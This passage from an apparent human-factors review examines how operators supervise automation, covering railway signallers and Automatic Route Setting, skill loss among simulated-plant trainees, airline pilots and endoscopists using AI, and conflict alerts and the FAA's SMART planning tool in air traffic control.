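A signaller's first duty is to keep trains apart. Under normal rules, only one train may occupy a section of track at a time, and the signaller sets each train's route by moving the points and clearing the signals ahead of it. When two trains need the same track, the signaller chooses which goes first, aiming to keep delays small.

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) matches each train that enters the area with its timetable entry and sets the route ahead. If two trains conflict, it uses their priority, current lateness and expected movements to calculate which order causes the least delay. It repeats the calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result at once, so it has no plan to display. A signaller can query it about a train, but the answer may be out of date half a minute later.

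Signallers can set a route before ARS does, take a single train out of ARS control, or switch ARS off for part of the area. They can also place a "reminder" on a signal, an electronic block that stops ARS from setting a route to or from that signal. Reminders are a safety device, but signallers often use them to steer the software. Signallers rarely switch ARS off completely, except in extreme disruption.

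Automatic route setting (ARS) is closest to a veto arrangement, because the signaller is responsible for the routes and the software's choices go ahead unless the signaller stops them. But ARS does not show its choices beforehand or allow time to object. The signaller has to guess what it will do and block it, since cancelling a route after it is set can turn a signal red in front of an approaching train. This puts ARS at about level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the software acts and the person then sees the result. Whenever the signaller looks away, the area runs under full automation. Trains keep moving under ARS if the signaller does nothing, whereas in older signal boxes they stopped.

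A separate safety system, the interlocking, refuses conflicting routes whether a person or ARS requests them, so most ARS mistakes cause delay rather than danger. A signaller who overrides a good decision also causes delay, so a missed error and a wrong override do roughly the same harm. The exception is problems that the software does not know about. One signaller described a train whose timetable entry would have sent it through a section that engineers had taken over for repairs.

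### Ninety minutes beside the signaller

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports observations of 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. The observations also appear in the thesis, so they describe ARS as it was before mid-2010. All the signallers were men with at least five years' experience of the system. The researchers chose centres where signallers reportedly used ARS a lot, a little or to varying degrees, and matched the workstations for difficulty as closely as they could.

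The observer made 24 observations, three at each workstation, each from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon. Three signallers were observed twice because they happened to be on duty again. Every five seconds the observer recorded one of five activities: monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or quiet time. At one centre she also recorded the use of cameras at level crossings. She split monitoring into active, when the signaller sat up, and passive, when he sat back with his eyes on the screens.

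Quiet time meant any activity not directly related to signalling, such as reading a newspaper, chatting or leaving the desk to make tea. Talking counted as communicating if it was about a train now on the screen, but as quiet time if it was about last week's incident. The observer recorded monitoring only when the signaller was doing nothing else, so a signaller who glanced at the screens while chatting could be recorded as having quiet time.

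On average, the signallers spent 48% of the session monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% (about 20 minutes) in quiet time. Among individuals, quiet time ranged from 4% to 66% and intervention from 1% to 19%, even though signallers at the same workstation saw nearly the same traffic. The study itself caused some of the quiet time, because two signallers spent much of their session talking to the researcher.

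It is also unclear how well a 90-minute session reflects a person's habits. Of the three men observed twice, one behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently, but there was disruption in one of his sessions. The third intervened far more in one session than in the other, although he was at the same workstation and trains ran smoothly on both days. The researchers could not explain the difference.

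### Who intervened and who did not

After the observation, each signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS". The researchers then ranked the three signallers at each workstation against one another as high, medium or low on each activity, so that a busy junction would not make its signallers look distrustful. They excluded two men whose sessions had included significant disruption, leaving 19 signallers.

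Signallers who monitored a lot answered no differently from those who monitored little, but the eight who intervened least differed significantly from the five who intervened most on seven statements. Those who intervened least agreed more that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, that it gave information about its intentions, that they could rely on it to work properly, that it would cope even where they had no reason to expect it to, and that they trusted it. They agreed less that it was unpredictable.

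Laboratory experiments had mostly found that trust in a machine depends most on its reliability and competence. In this study, the two groups differed on two of the three statements about understanding, but on only one of the six about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that the groups differed mainly in understanding, and that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust measured in a laboratory.

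The data do not support so sharp a contrast. With eight people in one group and five in the other, a difference had to exceed about 1.25 standard deviations to count as significant, so a difference of a full standard deviation would have counted as no difference. The groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on "I understand how ARS works" and about 1.4 on the reliability statement, and with only 13 people, chance could easily produce the gap between those two figures. The researchers also made 57 comparisons, of which about three would come out significant by chance. They found nine, all in the direction they had predicted, which makes a general link between trust and intervention believable, but the study can't rank the reasons for trust.

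The finding still agrees with the laboratory work on the central point, that people who trust a machine less do more of its job themselves. The disagreement over reliability probably arises because experimenters vary how reliable the machine is, so they can see whether trust changes with it, while the signallers all had much the same system. The signallers all agreed that it performed well in normal running, so their views of its reliability could not explain differences between groups. Reliability may decide whether people use a machine at all, while understanding accounts for the differences among those who use the same fairly reliable one.

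The questionnaire also measured only how well signallers thought they understood ARS. In interviews for the thesis, signallers knew that it matched trains to the timetable, but most were vague about how it resolved conflicts. Many described surprises, and one called it "predictably unpredictable". Some placed reminders to make sure it did what they wanted. A signaller who can't predict what ARS will do has good reason to intervene as a precaution, which would explain the link between understanding and intervention. Causation could also run the other way, if signallers who leave ARS alone have more chance to learn how it behaves.

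The one interviewee who found ARS fully predictable worked in a centre where it followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts. This fits Bainbridge's advice to accept some loss of efficiency in exchange for methods the operator can follow. The size of that loss in signalling depends on how much efficiency the more complicated calculations gain.

### Signalling with and without the automation

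*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015), by the same group, reports a simulator experiment that gives some idea of the gain. Six experienced signallers from a large London signal box worked on the simulator used to train the box's staff. In one half-hour run they set every route by hand. In another they could set up auto-routes, fixed paths that every arriving train follows until the signaller cancels them. In the third they had ARS. The order of the runs varied between signallers. Halfway through each run, the researchers announced the closure of a platform at a busy station, so trains had to go round it.

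The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable. The times in the table are averages for a quarter of an hour.

| | By hand | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 5.02 | 3.82 | 2.74 |
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance score (%) | 75.2 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
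| Time using the trackerball | 389 seconds | 185 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Passive monitoring | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

Both kinds of automation beat working by hand. ARS scored only three points higher than auto-routes, not a significant difference, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. The clearer advantage of ARS was consistency, since the six signallers' scores were much closer together with it. Balfe and colleagues therefore thought that simpler automation could bring much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

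Workload was lowest with ARS both before and after the platform closed, but the closure raised it by 1.9 points with ARS, compared with about 1.1 in the other two conditions. Workload with ARS was 2.6 points lower than with manual work in normal running and 1.8 points lower after the closure, so ARS helped less when there was more to do. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) describes the same pattern in aviation, where autopilots can leave pilots with too little to do in cruise and too much at take-off and landing. Real disruption is probably harder than the simulation, because the researchers deliberately excluded telephone calls and special rules. Interviewed signallers disagreed about whether ARS helps during disruption by running the rest of the area or makes matters worse.

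Signallers using automatic route setting (ARS) became less engaged when workload was low, but engaged again when they knew they were needed. In normal running, they sat back and watched for long periods, which they almost never did when they set the routes themselves. Once the platform closed, they sat up and watched about as actively as in the other conditions. Quiet time was highest with ARS in normal running, and after the closure it fell to the level of the auto-routes run.

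But they knew because someone told them. As with the stuck valve at Halden, the problem was outside the software, not a hidden error in it. The researchers also had only one performance score per run, so they could not tell whether ARS helped or hurt after the closure. The experiment supports the lumberjack model's claim about routine work but doesn't test its claim about failure.

### Two readings of quiet time

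In the field study, signallers with a lot of quiet time differed from the others on two statements. They found it easier to understand what ARS does, and they were more confident that ARS was right when they doubted one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues noted that this might have implications for complacency. Trusting ARS over one's own doubts also looks like early automation bias. The European Union Agency for Railways warns that people who choose to be less attentive are likely to do worse when they have to take over.

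The same evidence is also consistent with well-placed trust. ARS handles punctual trains well, and most of the sessions were uneventful. Quiet spells at the desk lasted 20 seconds on average, and nobody left his workstation for more than 2 minutes 55 seconds. In interviews, signallers said they would happily leave ARS alone for two to five minutes. They also said they closely watched junction approaches, late trains and trains coming out of depots, and paid much less attention to track without junctions. If they do this in practice, it is a sensible way to divide attention.

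Balfe interpreted the interviews as support for the view that the vigilance decrement may not exist in real systems. But neither the interviews nor the observations measured whether signallers missed anything, so they can't show whether it does.

The number of times a signaller intervenes doesn't show how well they are supervising automatic route setting (ARS). Suppose ARS makes 100 decisions in an evening, five of them poor. One signaller intervenes four times and corrects four of the poor decisions. Another also intervenes four times, but replaces a sound decision with a worse one each time and misses all five errors. An observer would record the same number of interventions for both, and possibly the same amount of quiet time. A third signaller who intervenes 12 times may be correcting more errors than either of them, or introducing more.

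Signallers are complacent, rather than justified in their trust, if they check automatic route setting (ARS) less often than the likelihood and consequences of its errors warrant. To test for this, researchers would need to log every route ARS sets and replay the same traffic on a simulator to find which choices caused avoidable delay. For each bad choice, they would need to know how long the signaller had to prevent the delay, and an eye tracker could show whether the signaller looked at the right place in that time. Signallers with a lot of quiet time would be complacent if they missed more of the errors that cause serious delay than their colleagues did in similar traffic, and a few more glances would have caught those errors. If they prevented as much delay as their colleagues, their trust would be well placed.

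The field study recorded hardly any such events. Thirteen of the 24 sessions ran without any problem, eight had minor ones and three had larger infrastructure faults that only slightly affected the signallers' work. Nobody counted the errors ARS made, so we don't know how often signallers caught them or wrongly overrode ARS. The sessions also took place in the late afternoon and lasted 90 minutes, so they provide little evidence about the end of a night shift.

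Even so, the signallers had worked with ARS for at least five years, far longer than any student in the laboratory experiments had worked with an aid. On average they were neutral about whether they trusted ARS, and three strongly disagreed that they did. They had seen it handle disruption badly many times, and in the Berlin experiments even one visible error made students check more carefully. Their wariness is therefore a poor guide to how operators would treat software that almost never makes a visible mistake.

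Signalling would be a good place to collect the missing data. ARS makes poor decisions in ordinary traffic, and the interlocking keeps most of them from becoming dangerous. A railway could therefore measure how many of these decisions its signallers catch, without planting errors in a simulator.

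## Loss of manual skill after long use of automation

A signaller who leaves most routes to the software gets little practice at setting them but must run the whole area by hand if the software fails. How well he copes will depend on which rarely used abilities people lose first, and how quickly. Bainbridge expected both physical skill and knowledge of the process to fade. Testing this in a control room would mean following working operators for years, but the experiments on simulated plants have followed students for a few weeks. The evidence about experienced professionals comes from airline pilots and, since 2025, from doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel.

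### Starting up a plant after two weeks away

Operators seldom start up a plant from scratch, but doing so takes many steps in a set order. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained 240 engineering students to start a simulated waste water plant. The 13 steps included setting a valve to 500 litres an hour, waiting until a tank held 200 litres and then opening the next valve. The students also had to check another tank every 50 seconds.

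Frank and Kluge ran the experiment three times, with 80 students and a different task each time. One task had a fixed order of steps and a three-minute time limit. In another, the last steps depended on the temperature of two heaters. In the third, students had to run a short extra sequence whenever a tank level crossed a limit, while continuing the start-up.

Everyone trained for two hours in the first week and had to reach a minimum output without the manual. In the second week, three-quarters of the students came back for a half-hour refresher. The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. The skill test group started it once, alone with the experimenter, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The rehearsal group did not operate the plant at all, but put the steps in order on a computer, looked for errors in a faulty sequence and answered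 questions about the controls. In the third week, all the students started the plant without help, and only their first attempt counted. (The paper gives both one and two weeks as the gap between the refresher and this test.)

The table shows each group's average output of purified gas in the final test, and the share of possible mistakes that the students made.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on temperature | Two sequences at once |
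|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 litres, 26% | 106 litres, 35% | 294 litres, 35% |
| Skill test | 135 litres, 39% | 160 litres, 60% | 159 litres, 48% |
| Rehearsal | 113 litres, 42% | 1 litre, 60% | 157 litres, 43% |
| None | 83 litres, 53% | 19 litres, 67% | 44 litres, 64% |

Students who later had no refresher averaged 337, 396 and 490 litres on the three tasks at the end of training, so their output fell by 75%, 95% and 91%. Students who had practised kept 63%, 28% and 68% of their output. Across the three tasks, students who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice reduced mistakes more than the skill test did. Mistakes did not differ between the skill test and the rehearsal, but students who had only rehearsed produced almost nothing on the task that depended on temperature.

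The scoring exaggerates the losses. Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts after training with only the first attempt two weeks later, which would usually be worse even if the student had forgotten nothing. This matters less for comparing the groups, because all of them were scored the same way. Students also took the final test without a manual, whereas a real crew would have the written procedure open and would probably lose less skill.

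Frank and Kluge explain the losses with psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's theory that people keep a skill they have learned but lose access to it as newer and more often used memories compete with it. If so, a short refresher should restore much more of the skill than its length suggests. Some older experiments fit this. In one, described in a review by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE (2021), people with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to get back to their former level. In another, people practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The longer practice made them better at first, but after two years without practice, the two groups performed alike. Extra training may therefore help people recover quickly without much improving their first attempt, which may be the only one they get in an emergency.

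An employer can't use these figures to estimate how fast licensed operators forget. A Ruhr University Bochum (2022) summary of a review of research on skill loss lists the complexity of the task and the way people learned it among the factors that affect how well they keep a skill. People with more experience, motivation and general ability are more likely to keep their skills for a long time. Experienced operators should therefore lose less in two weeks than students with two hours of training, but they may go years without performing a start-up.

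### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a full Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers expected the same pattern as in a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others, in which trained pilots who had not flown for four months could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

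To test their hand skills, the pilots flew a programmed route in three ways: on autopilot, by hand with a display that told them how to steer, and by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with everything switched off. Even so, the pilots rarely strayed from their course, and on the arrival and the approach to landing they did not do significantly worse by hand than on autopilot. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which was which.

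To test thinking skills, the researchers took away the flight computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which all had learned but none had practised recently. All but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But 7 of the 16 missed the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, 6 then failed to fly the published heading, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no mistakes.

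The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the warnings that normally report such failures. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when an altimeter lagged, only 11 of 16 compared it with another one, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half set it off four times or more before sorting out the problem.

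Casner and colleagues concluded that hand skills last once people have learned them well, but that thinking skills fade without use. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so the fading is an inference. The pilots also flew without the advice a copilot would normally give. But weaker hand skills can't explain most of the navigation errors, since the same pilots operated the beacon equipment without difficulty. They made these errors because they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that keeping this mental picture up to date is "flat-out intellectual work".

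Pilots whose thoughts drifted more from the flight tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they "set it and forget it". With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots reported their thoughts during the same simulator session, so the result shows only that drifting thoughts and errors occurred together in that session. A pilot who is struggling may also stop thinking ahead for other reasons.

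Most control-room work relies on the kind of cognitive skills that faded in the pilots. An operator can close a valve with a click, but the hard part is knowing which valve to close, when, and whether the reading that prompted the decision is right. Keeping a process steady by hand, Bainbridge's example of a physical skill, also depends on knowing how the plant responds. Written procedures give operators some protection against forgetting, but the pilots had charts in front of them, and many of their errors came from failing to consult them.

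### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Newer systems use AI to mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor searches.

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 for a randomised trial. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the endoscopists kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists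 time to get used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

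The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI or never use it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, and older people have more adenomas. Endoscopists found them in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points (6 ÷ 0.208) to produce the whole fall, far more than the small change in median age suggests. The share of men, who have more adenomas than women, rose. Age and sex therefore can't account for the result, but less visible differences between the patients might. The researchers did not know why 35% of the patients before the AI, and 40% afterwards, had come for the examination.

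Increased workload is a more serious alternative explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Endoscopists with 74% more patients may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked.

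The examinations with AI also give a reason for doubt. Earlier trials had found that AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average, but at these centres the rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Heavier workloads or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also do this if endoscopists had begun to rely on the AI's marks, so the low rate with AI doesn't establish the cause.

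The fall also varied between centres. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres where they were highest at the start. At the other two, they fell by only about 0.8 and 3.8 points, based on the counts in the paper. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to come down when measured again.

If the AI did cause the fall, disuse is an unlikely mechanism. The endoscopists still had plenty of practice, with 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. To rule out the passage of time as an explanation, Budzyń and colleagues argue that endoscopists this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, which also makes rapid skill decay unlikely. It is more plausible that the endoscopists looked less carefully. The researchers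 suggest something similar, that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be closer to complacency carried over into unassisted work, and it might go away as quickly as it developed.

### Replies and a trial in Norway

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, proposed another reading. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and move their attention to other parts, such as making sure that the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. On this view, the change is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills its doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the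 study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, the reviewers found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study.

A trial in Norway did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Unlike the Polish study, the trial measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for differences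 between patients, it was no better than before the AI.

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although a smaller loss would fit both studies. The Polish endoscopists were also switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to depend on it.

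Neither trial can separate the effect of AI from that of time. The Norwegian endoscopists all went through the three phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones took well over a year, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others has the same weakness. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline in that study, and that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, treats this as reassuring.

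### Losing a skill and never learning it

The Polish endoscopists had all been finding adenomas for years before they used AI, and the pilots had learned to navigate by beacon before they relied on a computer. Neither study provides much evidence about recruits who have worked with automation from their first day. NASA slides on why automated aircraft still crash list atrophied skills separately from general skills that pilots apparently never acquired.

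A test on the day the software fails can't show whether an operator has lost a skill or never learned it. Suppose two operators can both start up a plant by hand in six attempts out of ten. One managed nine out of ten before the AI came, and the other has never done better than six. The first may recover the skill in an afternoon, if the theory that people mainly lose access to unused skills is right, while the second needs the training she missed. To distinguish these cases, the company needs a score from before the operator began to rely on the AI. Without one, it could count how many practice attempts each operator needs to reach nine out of ten, since people who once had a skill usually regain it faster than beginners learn it.

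Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand control assumes that pilots mastered the skill at the start, and may not hold if airlines cut back early training. According to the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), someone who meets a high standard at the end of training may still fail some months later, because performance at that point is a poor guide to how much a person has learned. An AI could make training scores an even poorer guide by raising them while trainees use it.

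It is unclear whether AI stops trainees from learning. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but once it was removed they showed no measurable gain or loss. They had already done at least 100 colonoscopies by hand. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that training with AI led to better quality. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one talented trainee or one good teacher could account for the difference. Finding a polyp is also simpler to learn than running a plant. A trainee endoscopist can study the growth that the AI marks, but a trainee operator who watches an AI rebalance a process may never find out why it chose a particular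 valve.

### Keeping the skills

Simulator practice is the remedy with the best evidence. Frank and Kluge assigned refreshers at random in their experiments, and students who repeated the start-up made roughly half as many mistakes as those who had no refresher. However, the practice group did four start-ups and the skill test group did only one, so the practice group's advantage may come from the amount of practice rather than the method. Practice also has to be varied. Pilots who said that their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar faults. Similarly, practising with missed alarms did not stop the Berlin students from following wrong diagnoses.

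Frank and Kluge thought that a skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time than practice, but in their own experiments both took about half an hour. The test also needed an experimenter for each student, while students practised in groups of four. A test can also show who needs more training. Their earlier work suggests that people should carry out the procedure in such a test, not just describe it.

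There is little evidence that scheduled manual operation, which Bainbridge recommended, preserves skill. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between how often pilots practised hand flying and how well they did it, but with 16 pilots they could easily have missed one. They doubted that steering by hand on a computer's instructions maintains pilots' skill at reading the instruments. An operator who opens valves by hand on an AI's advice would likewise get little practice in deciding which to open. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly switching the AI off and keeping separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. But the Polish endoscopists already worked without the AI in 47% of their examinations. If the AI did reduce their detection rate, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

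None of these studies shows how often a licensed operator needs a refresher. A company with a training simulator could find out by randomly assigning crews to sessions every three, six or twelve months and opening each session with an unannounced fault, before any practice. The scores on that first fault would show how much skill the crews had lost over each interval. The fault would have to change every time, and the crews should have their usual procedures to hand, as they would in a real emergency.

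## Air traffic control: conflict warnings and the SMART planning tool

A controller handling a busy sector (a block of airspace assigned to one controller or a small team) practices all day, so skill decay is less of a worry than in a plant that runs automatically for months. Attention is a bigger worry, because a controller follows many aircraft at once, and software that also follows them may change where the controller looks. How much this matters depends on which of two jobs the software does.

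Separation means keeping aircraft apart minute by minute. At high altitude, aircraft must usually be at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Flow management means deciding, hours or days ahead, which routes flights should take round a storm and when they should leave, so that no sector receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. Traffic managers do this work and do not direct individual aircraft by radio.

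A separation mistake can kill people within minutes, so the controller has no time to study the reasons for a piece of advice. The radar record makes it easy to check the advice afterwards, because it shows how close the aircraft came. In flow management, a bad recommendation usually wastes time and fuel, and a manager may have hours to question it. But it may never be recognised as bad, because nobody sees how the day would have gone under another plan. Traffic managers can try advice from fairly new software at little risk, as long as controllers still keep the aircraft apart. Software that takes over separation needs much stronger evidence, and somebody has to be able to run the sector when it stops working.

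### Controllers with a conflict detector

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested an aid that pointed out pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. Experienced, fully qualified controllers used it in a simulation of Free Flight, a plan under which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share decisions with people on the ground. Conflicts are harder to foresee when aircraft leave the fixed airways.

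In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second it failed to point out one conflict, which controllers were better at detecting without the aid than with it. Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements, and the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

These were professionals doing something close to their own job, which the pooled laboratory experiments on the lumberjack model mostly lack. But the comparison rests on a single conflict, so it cannot show how often controllers would catch the aid's errors in general. It also does not show that controllers are better off without the aid. Suppose controllers detect 90% of conflicts by hand, 99% when the aid points them out, and 60% of those that the aid misses. If the aid misses a share x of all conflicts, controllers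 with the aid detect

0.99 × (1 − x) + 0.60 × x

This is more than 0.90 as long as x is below 0.09 / 0.39, or about 23%. With these invented figures, the aid could miss one conflict in five and still be worth having. The calculation overstates the aid's benefit if the conflicts it misses are also the hardest for people to see.

An aid's misses did no harm in the earlier simulation, where people only had to look for conflicts. Working controllers also talk to pilots, accept aircraft from neighbouring sectors and update flight data, and competing tasks like these seem to bring on complacency. Another simulation tracked where certified controllers looked. With more automation, the data controller, who assists the controller at the radar, looked less at the radar display and more at the decision tool. Heavier traffic had the reverse effect. More automation also raised workload in that study,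 whereas a reliable aid reduced it in Metzger and Parasuraman's. A decision tool can save a controller work, but it also adds a display to read.

### Alerts that watch the controller

Metzger and Parasuraman's aid found conflicts for controllers, who then had to watch for any it missed. With a conflict alert, the controller looks for conflicts and the software checks for any the controller overlooks. It projects each aircraft's path, often about two minutes ahead, and flashes a warning on the radar display if two aircraft will come too close. The controller then decides what to do. Most conflict alerts are rule-based programs that are much older than current AI.

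This is a sensible way to share the work, because software can check every pair of aircraft every few seconds without tiring. The arrangement's value depends on the controller's errors being independent of the software's. Suppose a controller overlooks one conflict in 1,000 and the alert misses one in 100. If the errors are independent, both miss the same conflict only once in 100,000. Now suppose the controller gradually leaves the searching to the alert and overlooks one conflict in 20. Both then miss one in 2,000, which is 50 times as many, even though the alert works as well as before.

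Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied cases over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, even though an automated conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that examining the possible conflicts the tool presents leaves controllers less time to search the radar for others, and they consider the problem far from solved. Because they set out to explain cases that went wrong, their work does not show whether the tool prevented more such cases than it caused.

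The trade-off should be measurable, because controllers already have to pass regular competence checks. *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies* (Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment that used eye tracking during such checks to see how much attention controllers gave to two conflict detection tools. If a simulated session also included a few conflicts that a tool failed to show, an air traffic service could estimate how often its controllers catch them.

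### Why most alerts can be false

Even when an alert system is very accurate, most of its alerts can be false if real conflicts are rare. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a conflict, and the system catches 99% of conflicts but also goes off in 1% of safe situations. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are conflicts, and the system goes off for 99 of them. It also goes off for 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. The controller therefore sees 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9%, are real.

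In general, if p is the share of situations that are conflicts, h the share of conflicts that the alert catches and f the share of safe situations in which it goes off, then

share of alerts that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Catching more conflicts would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real, since even an alert that caught all 100 conflicts would be right only 9.1% of the time. Cutting false alarms helps far more. If the false-alarm rate f were 0.1% instead of 1%, about half of the alerts would be real. Designers usually cut false alarms by waiting for a closer approach or a more certain projection before the alert goes off, which causes it to miss more conflicts. If this lowered the detection rate h from 99% to 90%, the alert would miss ten conflicts out of 100 instead of one.

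An alert's measured accuracy also depends on which situations the test counts. If a test includes thousands of pairs of aircraft that were never going to come near each other, the alert can score very well by staying silent, without giving the controller any new information. Researchers studying the accuracy of conflict tools in US control centres concluded that they needed advice from people who do the work to choose a fair set of aircraft encounters and a sensible standard of accuracy.

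A controller who ignored every alert in the example would be right 91% of the time, but would dangerously ignore the 9% of cases the alert exists for. Psychologists call the loss of trust caused by frequent false alerts the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence from working controllers is more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and others analysed 495 conflict alerts from US control centres, using recorded tracks to see which were real and how controllers responded. About 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers were ignoring real alerts or reacting to them later. Often the controller had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

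Controllers may cope well because they can check a conflict alert in seconds. The two aircraft are on the radar display in front of them, and they have usually been following both. An operator who gets a false alarm about a pump, by contrast, may have to open several displays to find out that it is false. The recorded alerts were right more than half the time, so they don't show how controllers would treat an alert that was right 9% of the time.

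### SMART and the traffic managers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using AI for flow management on 21 September 2026, with software called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It started with the three airports that serve Washington, D.C.: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, built SMART. Flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers were already using the company's similar product, Flyways AI.

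The company won a 12-year contract worth $875 million in June 2026. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* says the contract also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre, so SMART accounts for only part of that sum. Two months before the award, CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* said the AI software could cost $6 billion to $10 billion, which Congress had not yet provided.

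SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It forecasts where airspace will be too crowded, then recommends changes to routes or departure times. It uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. In April, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy gave the example of moving some flights a few minutes earlier or later to remove a bottleneck that the software could predict 45 days ahead.

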